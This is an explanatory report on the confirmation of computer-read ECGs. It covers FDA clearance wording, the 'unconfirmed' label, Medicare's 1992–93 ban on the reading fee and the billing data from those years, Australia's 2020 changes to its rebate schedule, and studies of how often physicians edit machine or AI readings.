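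The cost of preventing an injury by over-reading ECGs depends heavily on how often mistakes cause harm. In an invented example, a hospital records 100,000 ECGs a year, the first reader makes an important mistake on 1% of them, and 1% of those mistakes injure someone, for a total of ten injured patients. At Medicare's fee of $8.35, over-reading every tracing would cost $835,000, or $83,500 for each injury prevented, assuming the over-reader catches every mistake in time. The cost per injury prevented doubles to $167,000 if half the corrections come too late, and falls to $8,350 if every correction comes in time but mistakes injure patients ten times as often. The review could not establish the true harm rate, so these studies cannot prove the case for or against universal over-reading.

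Newer advice puts less weight on the reader's specialty. NAOHP recommends that trained clinicians read routine ECGs and follow written criteria for when to send one to a cardiologist. Its advice mostly concerns healthy workers, and a hospital that applied it to patients with chest pain would be taking a bigger risk. The approach also depends on the first reader recognising a difficult tracing, which is the skill in doubt. But it directs cardiologists' time to the tracings that the first reader found puzzling, and Medicare's payment rule partly supports it. Palmetto GBA will pay for a second reading of an emergency ECG for only a few reasons, and one is a questionable finding that the first physician wants another to examine.

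## The "unconfirmed" label and confirmation in ECG software

On GE's MAC 5000, a hospital ECG machine, the word "unconfirmed" beside the machine's diagnosis is an option in the setup menu. *Unconfirmed Reports*, a page from the machine's manual, describes two ways of showing whether a physician has confirmed an ECG. If the hospital chooses "Unconfirmed", that word appears on the report until a physician confirms the ECG, and then "Confirmed" replaces it. If the hospital chooses "Reviewed by", the reviewer's name appears only after confirmation, so a missing name is the only sign that the ECG is unconfirmed.

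The same menu lets the hospital print reports without the machine's diagnostic statements, with separate settings for normal and abnormal ECGs. A hospital worried that its staff would trust the software too much could leave the statements out, but it would then lose the software's help at night, when an inexperienced doctor may be the only reader.

### What the FDA clears

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates ECG software as a medical device, so a company needs its permission to sell a program in the United States. Most programs get it through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and states what the product is for. In FDA's *510(k) Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2006), GE states that its 12SL program gives the physician an initial interpretation, which "is then confirmed, edited, or deleted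 by the physician". Deutsch and colleagues tested this program at triage.

GE later softened the sentence. The 2010 clearance still used "is then confirmed", but the next one used "may then be confirmed", according to FDA records republished by the consulting firm Innolitics (*12SL ECG Analysis Program*, 2010; *12SL ECG Analysis Program*, 2015). GE gave no reason for the change. The older wording makes the physician's check part of normal use, while the newer wording could also describe a hospital where nobody signs the readings. GE may have been acknowledging common practice, since many ECGs seem never to have received a formal reading, including most of those at Montefiore before it went digital.

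None of this wording binds a hospital. The FDA controls what GE may claim for its program, and GE could not market 12SL as a replacement for the physician's reading. But the agency does not supervise medical practice, so a hospital that leaves an ECG unsigned does not violate the clearance.

Other manufacturers use stronger language. AliveCor's *Instructions for Use for Kardia 12L System* calls the automated analysis "provisional" and tells users not to act on it until a qualified physician has reviewed it. This requires a review but not a signed report, so an emergency physician who reads the tracing herself meets the condition even if a cardiologist signs 17 hours later. AliveCor's *Kardia 12L One Pager* (2024) repeats the warning but accepts any health professional who can read an ECG independently. It also notes that the FDA cleared the algorithm as substantially equivalent to GE's 12SL.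 The two programs nevertheless carry noticeably different warnings. Another company's clearance, which Innolitics quotes, offers the machine reading "on an advisory basis only".

### The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision software

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

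1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from the body.
2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses and test results.
3. It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the clinician check the reasons for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

ECG software fails the first condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) counts the ECG waveform as a pattern from a signal, so a program that measures the waveform or detects an abnormal rhythm is analysing a pattern. The FDA added that single measurements, such as a blood pressure taken at a visit, generally do not form a pattern. A ten-second ECG still counts as one, even though it is also recorded once, because the agency lists the ECG waveform by name. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) called the new language "more a clarification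 than a real change".

A physician's reading can affect how the FDA treats other software that uses the ECG. The agency lists an ECG report on which a clinician has noted signs of atrial fibrillation as an example of medical information. A program that takes this diagnosis from the report and lists possible treatments could fall outside device regulation if it met the other conditions. If the program derived the diagnosis from the waveform, it would need clearance.

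*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, describes a program that combines ST-segment changes from ECG reports with blood tests to find patients who may be having a heart attack. The program is still a device even though it does not process the ECG waveform, because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision.

The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The agency expects this to be worse in an emergency, when a clinician has little time to consider anything else. A physician with ten minutes to read a chest pain ECG is in that position. But the guidance is non-binding and concerns which products the FDA oversees, so it neither requires hospitals to confirm ECGs nor sets a deadline for doing so.

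### Technical standards and professional advice

Manufacturers also follow international engineering standards for ECG equipment. An earlier standard required them to test the accuracy of the software's diagnostic statements, but the current ones do not, according to Young's *Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation*. A proposed replacement, 80601-2-86, would restore the requirement. The committee was preparing a second draft when Young wrote.

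For its 2015 clearance, GE relied on one of the current standards, engineering tests and a comparison with the program's previous version, and did no clinical studies. GE listed "performance testing" among its checks, but the published summary gives no results, so a hospital cannot tell from it how often the program is right when it prints "atrial fibrillation". The "unconfirmed" label does not help either, because good and poor programs print it in the same form.

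Young also writes that the outputs of all ECG programs "require physician overread", citing, among other sources, a 2007 joint statement from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology Foundation and the Heart Rhythm Society (Kligfield et al., *Standardization and Interpretation of the ECG, Part I*). The 2017 review *Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms* also describes over-reading and confirmation by an experienced reader as essential. These are recommendations, and the societies do not penalize hospitals that ignore them, although a patient's lawyer could cite them as evidence of good practice.

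| Source | The physician's check | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance of 12SL, 2006 | Described as part of normal use | GE, in what it claims for the program |
| Innolitics' copy of the 2015 clearance | Described as something the physician may do | GE, in what it claims for the program |
| AliveCor's instructions | Needed before anyone acts on the reading | Nobody directly; it is advice to users |
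| FDA guidance, 2026 | Not required of hospitals | Nobody; it sets out the agency's current view |
| 2007 statement, as Young cites it | Required for every machine reading | Nobody; it is professional advice |

The "unconfirmed" label comes from the software that manufacturers supply and hospitals configure, where its main use is to show which ECGs still need a signature. Neither of GE's clearances in the table uses the word.

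### From draft to final report

Suppose a technician records an ECG from a man on a surgical ward at 14:05 on a Tuesday. He is shivering, and the machine mistakes the muscle noise for atrial fibrillation. The report then typically goes through these steps:

1. The ECG machine sends the tracing and its diagnostic statements to the hospital's ECG system, which stores them as unconfirmed. Clinicians can open or print them immediately.
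2. Staff or software put the ECG in a physician's queue. At Massachusetts General Hospital, the ECG laboratory checks each recording and sends it to the right "basket", as described by Muthal and Kapadia (2020), in *MUSE V9 System Summary*. MUSE is GE's system for storing and editing ECGs.
3. A cardiologist opens the ECG and sees the tracing with the machine's text already in the report. She can compare it with the patient's earlier ECGs.
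4. She deletes "atrial fibrillation" and enters "sinus rhythm". If the machine had been right, she could have left the text alone.
5. She confirms the report. The system records her name and the time, and the status changes from unconfirmed to confirmed.

When a physician confirms an ECG, the software enters her name in the patient's file automatically, according to GE's *CardioSys User Manual*. At the Maine hospitals, the same click also starts the bill. GE HealthCare's *MUSE User Group* quotes a customer at Pocono Medical Center as saying, "Press a button, and the billing is processed." The customer also reported that an ECG took 10 minutes to capture, down from 45 on paper. Vendors choose flattering quotations, but this one suggests that hospitals value confirmation partly as a billing step.

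Some hospitals have a status between unconfirmed and confirmed. According to *ECG, Holter and Stress Testing*, Niagara Health's guide for clinicians in Ontario, when someone in the emergency department has entered a preliminary reading, the signature line shows "Transcribed by" and that person's name instead of "Unconfirmed Report". A cardiologist or ward doctor can then see that a colleague has already looked at the tracing, but a hurried reader could mistake the named report for a final one.

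### Why accepting is easier than correcting

In the example, the cardiologist could have accepted the wrong diagnosis with one action. To correct it, she had to select the statement, delete it, start typing, choose a replacement and confirm. At Niagara, she might also have to change a separate ECG classification that the machine has filled in. If she corrected the diagnosis but forgot the classification, the two could conflict in the report.

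If every action takes three seconds, accepting a reading takes three seconds and the five-step correction takes 15. A cardiologist who corrects 30 of 100 ECGs would spend six extra minutes. At an average of 30 seconds per tracing, that is a noticeable share of a 50-minute session, and Medicare pays nothing more for the extra work.

Missed findings are probably a bigger problem than false ones. A cardiologist can check a printed diagnosis against the tracing, but when the software misses a heart attack, the report doesn't mention it and she has to notice it on the tracing herself. Kraik and colleagues found that omissions were about as common as false findings.

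Niagara's software reduces typing by suggesting statements, with the most frequently used first. This should save time on ordinary corrections, but a physician looking for a rare diagnosis would have to type more or settle for a similar one.

A hospital could instead start with an empty report and show the machine's reading only after the physician has entered her own. Every normal ECG would take longer, though, and she might resent typing findings the software had already produced. Young believes that ECG programs strongly influence physicians' interpretations, but he also cites evidence that they can improve an over-read, for instance by flagging something the reader would have missed. Showing the machine's reading second would keep that benefit, provided the physician could still revise her interpretation.

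### What the system records

ECG systems can keep the machine's reading separate from the physician's. The ECG file format from ISO (2023), the international standards body, has a section for the manufacturer's statements and "data related to the overreading trail". Hillrom, which makes ECG equipment, stores manually entered statements separately from the machine's. Hospitals can therefore look for long runs of reports that physicians left unchanged, which an auditor checking single claims would miss.

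A name and a time identify who confirmed the report and when, but the physician's attention is harder to measure. Record systems usually log who opened a file, so a hospital might estimate how long the tracing was on the screen. But a physician may leave an ECG open for ten minutes while on the phone, and an expert may read a normal one properly in five seconds. Viewing time is most useful at the extremes, such as when a physician confirms 60 ECGs in one minute and could not have read them all.

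The "Batch Accelerator" at the Maine hospitals speeds up the queue but still gives the physician a chance to look at each tracing. Batch confirmation, in which one command signs many reports, could sign reports for tracings the physician never looked at, and so could automatic confirmation after a set delay. Hospitals publish little about these settings, so it is hard to know whether any use them for ECGs. The Medicare contractor CGS bans automatic signatures, which suggests that some medical record systems have used them. A hospital that confirmed ECGs this way could not validly claim the reading fee.

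### The wait for confirmation

Clinicians use the machine's text long before anyone confirms it. The best published measure of this delay is still the 17-hour median at Montefiore, which comes from one children's hospital and is more than a decade old.

Even an ordinary delay leaves many reports unconfirmed. A hospital that records 100,000 ECGs a year produces about 274 a day. If each waited 17 hours for confirmation, about 194 would be unconfirmed at any moment. That backlog would stay the same size as long as physicians kept pace, but if they fell behind by 20 ECGs a day, it would grow by 600 in a month.

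*Alleged Issues in the Cardiology Department* (2020), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), documented one such backlog at the Richard L. Roudebush VA Medical Center in Indianapolis, where ECGs were waiting for over-reads in May and August 2018. Staff blamed duplicate reports, cardiologists' heavy clinical workload and having to read ECGs for two other VA hospitals. The inspectors also found that six of the hospital's eight cardiologists had left since October 2016. The chief of cardiology had told the cardiologists to confirm other clinicians' ECG readings, but no national or local policy required this or set a deadline.

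The inspectors nevertheless rejected the complaint that ECGs were not read on time. They measured the time from the test to the "initial interpretation", and the machine supplies initial results immediately. They regarded the ordering clinician's review as the second reading and the cardiologist's as a third, for quality assurance. By that measure, an ECG would not count as late even if a cardiologist took months to read it.

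The inspectors found no harm from the backlog in the patient records they reviewed. This is reassuring, but they did not publish how many ECGs were waiting, how long they waited or how often a cardiologist eventually disagreed with the first reading. A late over-read would rarely have mattered if the ordering clinicians had read the tracings carefully. But if some had relied on the printed diagnosis, the inspectors might have had to examine many records to find an injury.

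VA hospitals generally cannot bill Medicare, so the reading fee gave this hospital no reason to clear its backlog. Medicare pays for late readings, a practice the HHS inspector general criticised. Those payments may at least push other hospitals to get every tracing signed eventually, but one hospital's backlog cannot show how large that effect is.

### Whether the label works as a warning

The label probably helps most when someone opens the chart later. Suppose a nurse prepares the man on the surgical ward for an operation two days after his ECG. She can see from the label which diagnoses a physician has accepted. If an arrhythmia is unconfirmed, she can ask someone to look at the tracing before the team delays surgery for a problem he may not have. GE Healthcare's *MUSE ECG Insights User's Guide* also describes dashboards that filter ECGs by status and location, which should make it easy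 for managers to spot a growing backlog.

The label is much less informative in the emergency department. Nearly every ECG there is unconfirmed when the physician needs it, so the label appears on correct and incorrect readings alike. Most of those readings are good enough that nobody later changes them, so physicians would quickly learn to ignore the label.

Confidence in the software makes this more likely, because a clinician who thinks it is rarely wrong has little reason to pause over the word "unconfirmed". In Indianapolis, the chief of cardiology estimated that machine readings were 97% to 99% accurate, another cardiologist said 99%, and a regional expert guessed 95%. But physicians at Cedars-Sinai altered 31.3% of machine readings, though many of those changes may have been minor.

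None of this proves that clinicians ignore the label. A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same ECGs, some with wrong machine readings, and print "unconfirmed" for only one group. If both groups accepted the wrong diagnoses equally often, the label would not be protecting patients when clinicians make decisions. It could still be worth keeping for the nurse on the surgical ward and for the cardiologist's queue.

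The label also cannot alert anyone to a correction. In Indianapolis, staff told the inspectors that a cardiologist who disagreed with the ordering clinician would notify that clinician. A status change in the ECG system cannot replace that notification, because the clinician may have no reason to open the report again. If the clinician printed the ECG and sent it with the patient to another hospital, the paper copy will still show "atrial fibrillation" and "unconfirmed" after the cardiologist has corrected the electronic one.

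## What happened when the fee was withdrawn or changed

Hospitals arrange over-reads for several reasons at once, including their own policies, the risk of a lawsuit and Medicare's reading fee, so it is hard to tell how much the fee contributes. Congress stopped the fee for most ECGs in 1992 and 1993 and then restored it, which was close to an experiment on the fee's effect. The change could have affected how many ECGs physicians ordered, whether another physician over-read them, and how carefully. Medicare's billing records contain some evidence on ordering, very little on over-reading and none on how carefully the ECGs were read.

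### The 1990 budget law

Section 4109 of a budget act, U.S. Congress' *H.R.5835* (1990), withdrew the fee from 1 January 1992. When a physician performed or ordered an ECG as part of a visit or consultation that Medicare paid for, Medicare would pay nothing for interpreting the ECG, though it still paid for the recording. Physicians could not bill the patient instead, and those who did so knowingly and wilfully risked sanctions.

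Congress applied the ban even to physicians who had not seen the patient. If an internist ordered an ECG on her ward round and a cardiologist read it that evening, Medicare did not pay the cardiologist for the reading. Medicare could still pay for interpreting an ECG unconnected with a paid visit, but such ECGs were rare. Physicians billed for about 29 million interpretations of routine ECGs in 1991 and about 650,000 in 1992.

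The section gives no reasons for the ban, but it appears among cuts to radiology, anaesthesia, pathology and procedures that Congress considered overpriced. In *Medicare and the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990*, an analysis for the Congressional Budget Office, Christensen, Komisar and Harrison (1991) counted the ban as one of two further reductions in physicians' payments due in 1992. The other reduced that year's fee increase by 0.4 percentage points. They expected the whole act to lower net federal spending on Medicare by $48.3 billion from 1991 to 1995.

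The ECG ban could have accounted for only a small part of that total. Assuming an average reading fee of $10, the 29 million interpretations in 1991 cost $290 million. Medicare normally pays 80% of a physician's fee and the patient pays the rest, so the ban would have saved the programme about $230 million a year. Over the four years from 1992, that comes to roughly 2% of the act's total.

There was also a reasonable argument for the ban on its merits. A physician who orders an ECG to help make a decision has to look at it anyway, and by 1990 the machine often produced a first draft of the report. The argument is much weaker for a cardiologist who reads other doctors' tracings from a worklist, because no visit fee covers that work.

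### Moving the money into visits

The ban began on the same day as Medicare's national fee schedule. HCFA had to set the first conversion factor so that the new schedule cost about as much as the old system. Congress told HCFA to make the calculation as if the ECG ban had already applied in 1991. Suppose Medicare had spent $100 on physicians in 1991, including $2 on ECG interpretations. The instruction would have lowered HCFA's target to $98, so the government would have kept the $2 instead of spending it on other services.

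HCFA also added the value of ECG interpretations to visits and consultations, according to *Access to Medicare Physician Services* (Zuckerman, Norton and colleagues, 1997), an Urban Institute report. Visits therefore made up a larger share of a smaller total.

This arrangement favoured physicians who ordered few ECGs. Suppose the reading fee had been $10 and one visit in ten involved an ECG, so HCFA replaced the fee by adding $1 to the payment for every visit. A doctor with 1,000 visits and 100 ECGs would break even. With the same number of visits, a doctor with 30 ECGs would gain $700, and one with 300 would lose $2,000. A hospital cardiologist who read 5,000 tracings for colleagues and saw few patients of his own would lose nearly $50,000.

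The reform also changed doctors' incentive to order an ECG for each new patient. Before, a doctor who ordered and read an ECG earned an extra fee. Afterward, she earned the same for the visit whether or not she ordered the test, although her practice could still charge for recording it.

### The campaign to restore the fee

The ban had been in force for a year when Robert Torricelli, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, introduced the *Medicare EKG Payment Restoration Act of 1993*. The bill would have restored the separate reading fee and reduced the value of visits to match. It would also have given the federal Agency for Health Care Policy and Research six months to write guidelines on when physicians should use ECGs. The agency would then have studied how restoring the fee affected the number and cost of ECGs.

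In February Benjamin Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, introduced another bill under the same title. It had 37 cosponsors, 22 Democrats and 15 Republicans, and included special rules to keep the change budget-neutral, according to ProPublica's *Medicare EKG Payment Restoration Act of 1993* (1993), a page in the news organisation's database of bills. Despite these rules, spending could still rise if physicians responded to the fee by ordering more ECGs, a possibility that Torricelli's study would have examined.

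Congress instead restored the fee in section 13514 of that year's budget law, enacted on 10 August 1993, for services from 1 January 1994. The resulting paragraph, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Payment for physicians' services* (2010), requires the government to pay separately for interpreting an ECG linked to a visit and to exclude interpretations from the value of visits and consultations. It contains no guidelines or study.

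HCFA cut payments for visits by the amount it had added in 1992, so physicians who had gained from the ban lost from its repeal. The repeal also reopened the question of who should receive the fee for an emergency patient's ECG. HCFA noted in its 1995 rule that the new law had made its old manual instructions on ECGs obsolete.

### What physicians billed

Zuckerman and colleagues counted ECG bills from summaries of all physicians' claims to Medicare's carriers. The table gives their figures for routine ECGs, in millions. The last two columns add the codes together.

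| Year | Whole service (93000) | Tracing only (93005) | Interpretation only (93010) | All tracings | All interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 9.10 | 0.50 | 13.44 | 9.60 | 22.54 |
| 1991 | 10.68 | 0.29 | 18.24 | 10.96 | 28.92 |
| 1992 | 0.60 | 9.52 | 0.04 | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| 1993 | 0.42 | 9.88 | 0.01 | 10.30 | 0.43 |
| 1994 | 8.94 | 2.09 | 18.18 | 11.02 | 27.11 |

Physicians changed their billing almost at once. In 1992, practices that had billed for the whole service switched to the code for the tracing alone, and bills for interpretation alone nearly disappeared. Both changes largely reversed in 1994. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that either physicians had understood and followed the new rules or carriers had enforced them.

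### The effect on ordering

The tracings in the table come mainly from physicians' offices, because hospitals bill separately for recording an ECG. The number of tracings fell by 8% in 1992, after growing by an average of 2.7% a year since 1986. It rose by 2% in 1993, with the ban still in force, and by 7% in 1994, when the fee returned. This is what one would expect if the fee encouraged some physicians to order ECGs they would otherwise have skipped.

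Other changes in 1992 could also explain the drop. The new fee schedule cut Medicare's average payment for tests by 12% that year. The volume of continuous ECG monitoring, which the ban did not cover, fell by about 6% per patient in 1992 and kept falling for the next two years. But exercise stress tests grew by about 12%. Because other heart tests moved in both directions, the ban could account for most of the 8% drop or very little of it.

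The test was also weak because practices still received a fee for every tracing they recorded. Withdrawing both fees would presumably have affected ordering more, but it would also have left practices without reimbursement for the machine and the technician.

Physicians may have made up some of the lost income by providing other services. Medicare's actuaries assumed that when a fee fell, extra services would cancel half of the saving. Zuckerman and colleagues estimated that extra services cancelled 19% of it on average. They also found signs that physicians provide more of one service when Medicare cuts the price of another. When the reading fee was zero, a physician could not make up the income by reading more ECGs, but could see patients more often or order a different test, which a count of ECGs alone would miss.

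### Whether anyone over-read the tracings

Bills for interpretation alone, which before the ban came largely from cardiologists and other physicians reading hospital ECGs, fell from 18.2 million in 1991 to 42,000 in 1992. These records do not show whether cardiologists went on signing tracings without pay or stopped, because they would have sent no bill in either case. The data also leave out the hospitals' own charges for recording ECGs, so the number of tracings waiting to be read is unknown.

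The recovery is a little more informative. The number of times physicians billed for interpretation alone in 1994 differed from the 1991 number by only 0.4%. Hospitals could hardly have rebuilt a national system of reading panels and worklists that quickly, so most had probably kept theirs in some form. Their medical staff rules would have required signatures whether or not Medicare paid for them. But a panel could have kept operating while reading fewer tracings or reading them months late.

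Hospitals also had reasons to pay. Many require an ECG before surgery even for patients without symptoms, which Medicare does not cover. AAPC advises cardiologists to negotiate a flat fee from the hospital for these readings, since the hospital needs them for quality assurance. Some hospitals may have made similar arrangements during the ban. If so, over-reading continued because hospitals paid for it, and the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if nobody paid.

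Office ECGs are less of a concern, because the physician who ordered the tracing had a patient waiting and a reason to look at it. It is unclear whether she still wrote a full report. Even in 1994, practices billed for about 2.1 million tracings without an interpretation, seven times as many as in 1991. Some probably sent the tracing to another physician, who billed for the reading, while others may have kept using the code they had learned during the ban.

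### Whether readers took less care

No published study seems to have compared the accuracy of ECG readings before, during and after the ban. The ban could plausibly have made readings more or less accurate. Cardiologists who earned nothing for reading ECGs might have signed them as fast as possible, or they might have read only the tracings that worried their colleagues and spent longer on each.

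A hospital that had kept both the machine readings and the signed reports could have tested whether the fee affected how closely cardiologists read ECGs. If its cardiologists had changed 25% of the machine readings in 1991, 10% in 1993 and 25% again in 1994, with the same software throughout, that would have been strong evidence that they looked less closely when unpaid. If the rate had stayed at 25% while the number of signed reports halved, the fee would have affected how many tracings they read but not how well they read them. The bills that Zuckerman and colleagues counted can't be used to tell these cases apart.

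### Physicians who bill for reading order more

More direct evidence on ordering comes from a few years after the fee returned. *Variation in routine electrocardiogram use in academic primary care practice* (Stafford and Misra, 2001) used billing records from October 1996 to September 1997 to study ten internal medicine practices affiliated with a large city teaching hospital. The study excluded patients with known heart disease or symptoms suggesting it, so that the remaining ECGs would mostly be routine. This left 190,238 visits by 69,921 patients to 125 clinicians.

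The clinicians ordered an ECG at 4.4% of these visits. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and five key diagnoses, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 8.6% between practices and from 0% to 24% between individual clinicians. As expected, older patients, men and people with certain other illnesses had more ECGs. Patients on Medicare also had more than others. Clinicians who billed for interpreting ECGs ordered more of them, as did older male clinicians.

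The link between billing and ordering does not prove that the fee caused the extra tests. A physician who likes ECGs and feels confident reading them will probably order more and bill for them. The researchers also counted orders through billing systems, so they may have missed a larger share of the ECGs ordered by clinicians who didn't bill.

The sums involved were small, too. The middle half of clinicians ordered ECGs at between 1.4% and 4.7% of visits, or about 21 to 71 ECGs for someone with 1,500 visits a year. At Medicare's current rate for the whole service, the extra 50 would bring in about $770 a year. Few physicians would change how they practise for that amount, though a practice that had bought an ECG machine might encourage its use.

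Still, the finding matches the direction of the changes in 1992 and 1994, and it concerns the patients for whom an ECG is most optional. If the fee encourages ordering, it does so where the same physician or practice both orders and reads the test. A cardiologist who reads from a hospital worklist does not decide how many tracings arrive on it. A payer worried about unnecessary ECGs could therefore restrict the fee for physicians who read ECGs they ordered themselves, and keep paying for readings that another physician requested.

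### Australia's 2020 changes

Australia did something close to this on 1 August 2020. Its national insurance scheme, also called Medicare, pays set rebates for the items in a published schedule. Until then, a general practitioner (GP) could claim for both recording and reporting a 12-lead ECG. The new schedule divided the service into four items:

| Item | Service | Who may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 11707 | Tracing only | Any medical practitioner, including GPs |
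| 11714 | Tracing and clinical note | Specialists and consultant physicians |
| 11704 | Tracing and formal report | Specialists and consultant physicians, at another practitioner's request |
| 11705 | Formal report only | Specialists and consultant physicians, at another practitioner's request |

A formal report must interpret the tracing and explain what the findings mean for the patient's care, in addition to any measurements the machine produced. A signed machine reading would not meet this definition, and adding the word "agree" probably would not change that. A specialist who uses the ECG while seeing the patient writes a clinical note, which is a lesser record.

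Australia's tracing-only item is stricter than the American code 93005, which does not require a physician to look at the result. The Australian item requires that the tracing be needed for a clinical decision and that somebody review it soon enough to catch a dangerous abnormality, but it does not require a full interpretation.

Suppose a GP in Brisbane records an ECG for a man with palpitations. The machine prints "atrial fibrillation", and she checks the tracing, agrees and starts treatment. Before August 2020 she could have claimed for both the recording and the report. Under the new schedule she can claim only for the tracing, at a lower rebate, although she does the same work. If she is unsure, she can ask a cardiologist for a formal report, and the cardiologist can claim for it. The cardiologist now reads the tracing only if the GP has doubts, so a GP who confidently accepts a wrong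 machine reading will not ask for a report.

The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners opposed the change, arguing that GPs interpret ECGs themselves and should be paid for it. It had a point, because the schedule pays for the reading according to the doctor's specialty, which American Medicare refused to do in its 1995 emergency department rule. But paying GPs for every report gave them the kind of incentive that Stafford and Misra's results suggest may matter.

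The change is no better a test of care than the American ban. GPs stopped claiming for reports because the schedule no longer let them, so a fall in those claims is not evidence of how they read tracings. The total number of ECGs is also hard to interpret because the change came in the first year of the pandemic, when many consultations had moved to the telephone.

### Over-reading without a fee for each ECG

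In Britain's National Health Service, most hospital doctors earn a salary and are not paid per ECG. The doctor treating the patient usually reads the tracing and writes the finding in the notes, and a cardiologist gets involved when asked. This avoids giving doctors a financial reason to order ECGs and saves cardiologists from reading thousands of normal tracings. The drawback is the same as in Brisbane. A hospital could instead tell its salaried doctors to over-read every ECG, but the Indianapolis VA hospital built up its backlog under such an instruction.

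British GPs and clinics can buy ECG readings from outside companies, including the remote services that NICE described. A company paid per report has the same reason to read quickly as an American cardiologist, but the buyer can write a deadline and regular quality checks into the contract and change supplier if reports are late or wrong. American Medicare sets no such terms when it pays for a reading.

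## What physicians change when they confirm a machine reading

Chiu and colleagues did the largest recent count of physicians' changes to machine readings, using 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. The ECGs came from clinics, wards, operating rooms and the emergency department. For each one, Chiu's team compared the draft from GE's 12SL program with the report that a physician had finalised. They counted any difference in the text as a modification, whether the physician had deleted a diagnosis of heart attack or reworded a phrase. Physicians modified 49,889 reports, or 31.3%.

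The study used a selected sample of the hospital's ECGs. Cedars-Sinai recorded 769,088 ECGs in those years, and 104 physicians finalised the ones in the study. The researchers excluded reports that no physician had reviewed and those from physicians who changed nearly everything they read. They also took only 10,000 ECGs from each of eight physicians who read far more than their colleagues. Those eight still account for half the sample, so their habits strongly affect the result. The researchers describe no similar exclusion for physicians who changed almost nothing.

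### Which diagnoses physicians change

Physicians most often added the statement "prolonged QT interval", in 2,565 reports, followed by "electronic ventricular pacemaker" in 1,826. They most often deleted "inferior infarct", an old or new heart attack in the lower wall of the heart, in 1,925 reports. "Anterior infarct", the same diagnosis for the front wall, was second with 1,371 deletions. "Sinus rhythm" was third on both lists, added to 1,619 reports and removed from 1,245.

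Among reports that they changed in some way, physicians deleted "inferior infarct" from 32.0% of those that contained it and "anterior infarct" from 44.6%. The shares across all reports must be lower, because unchanged reports kept these statements.

Physicians deleted diagnoses of heart attack and ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, far more often than they added them, with 7,290 deletions and 869 additions across 14 terms. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the software often reports these problems where there are none. That is probably the main reason for the imbalance, but physicians may also overlook omissions, because a false heart attack diagnosis in the draft is easier to notice than a missing one. The most common addition overall, "prolonged QT interval", takes less searching because physicians can add it from the QT interval the machine prints.

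Other predictors of a change were mostly weak. ECGs whose reports were changed had a slightly faster average heart rate (86 beats a minute, against 80) and a slightly wider QRS complex. By the study's counts, physicians changed 32.0% of the ECGs recorded outside working hours and 30.4% of the rest. The rate barely differed between general wards and intensive care. Physicians' experience mattered more, but the rate did not rise or fall steadily with it. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%.

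### A rate that more than halved

Physicians changed 31.3% of reports on average, but that share fell substantially over time. The table gives the share for each period, with the version of the GE program that produced most of the drafts.

| Years | ECGs in the sample | Reports changed | Most common software version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 20 (62% of drafts) |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 22 (44%) |
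| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 22 (88%) |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 22 (72%) |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 22 (65%) |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 23 (51%) |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 23 (98%) |

Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the fall, but it can't explain all of it, because physicians also changed a smaller share of the drafts from version 22 alone. In 2015–16 they changed about 4,567 reports, and only 1,111 of that period's drafts came from other versions, so they must have changed at least 41% of the version 22 drafts. In 2019–20 they changed about 2,600 reports in all, which would be no more than 33% of the version 22 drafts even if every changed report had come from that version.

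Something other than the version number therefore changed between those years. The hospital may have recorded more normal ECGs, different physicians may have done the reading, or the same physicians may have begun to accept more of the machine's readings. The researchers could not account for staff turnover or changes in hospital practice, and no expert checked the reports that physicians had left unchanged.

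### Checking the signed reports too

An older comparison from the Mayo Clinic included that check. Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues (2021), in *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation*, randomly chose 500 ECGs recorded between 2007 and 2017, each from a different patient. They compared three readings of each ECG, one from GE's 12SL program, one from a new AI model trained on nearly 2.5 million Mayo ECGs, and the final report a cardiologist had signed at the time. Three heart rhythm specialists judged the readings without knowing where each came from.

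| Reading | No change needed | Minor edits needed | Major edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12SL program | 63.9% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| AI model | 70.5% | 21.3% | 8.2% |
| Signed report | 74.5% | 19.5% | 6.0% |

The specialists would have changed 36% of the 12SL readings in some way, close to the share that physicians changed at Cedars-Sinai. But they would also have changed about a quarter of the reports that cardiologists had already signed, so many edits to an ECG report must come down to one reader's preferences. One specialist thought that 2.8% of the signed reports needed major edits, while another thought 10.6% did.

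The figure of 6.0% could be too low or too high. On 205 of the 500 ECGs, all three readings were identical, and the researchers counted these as correct without specialist review. If the cardiologist had signed a mistake made by the program, a model trained on signed reports could easily have repeated it, and nobody would have noticed. But the cardiologists knew the patients' histories and the specialists did not, so some of the readings counted as errors may have been right. Mayo and several of the researchers also had potential financial interests in AliveCor.

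The Mayo study is out of date as a test of AI, because its model is at least five years old and its ECGs are older. A newer British test, *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* (2025), reported a perfect score for an app on eight diagnoses. Healthcare professionals got between 38% and 92% right, depending on the diagnosis. The app was slower, taking 35 seconds on a normal ECG compared with about 25 for a person. But the app and the professionals worked separately, so the test does not show how much of the app's output a physician would have changed. Counts of physicians' edits at hospitals that use such models in patient care, as in the alternating-day emergency department trial, would be more useful than the Mayo figures.

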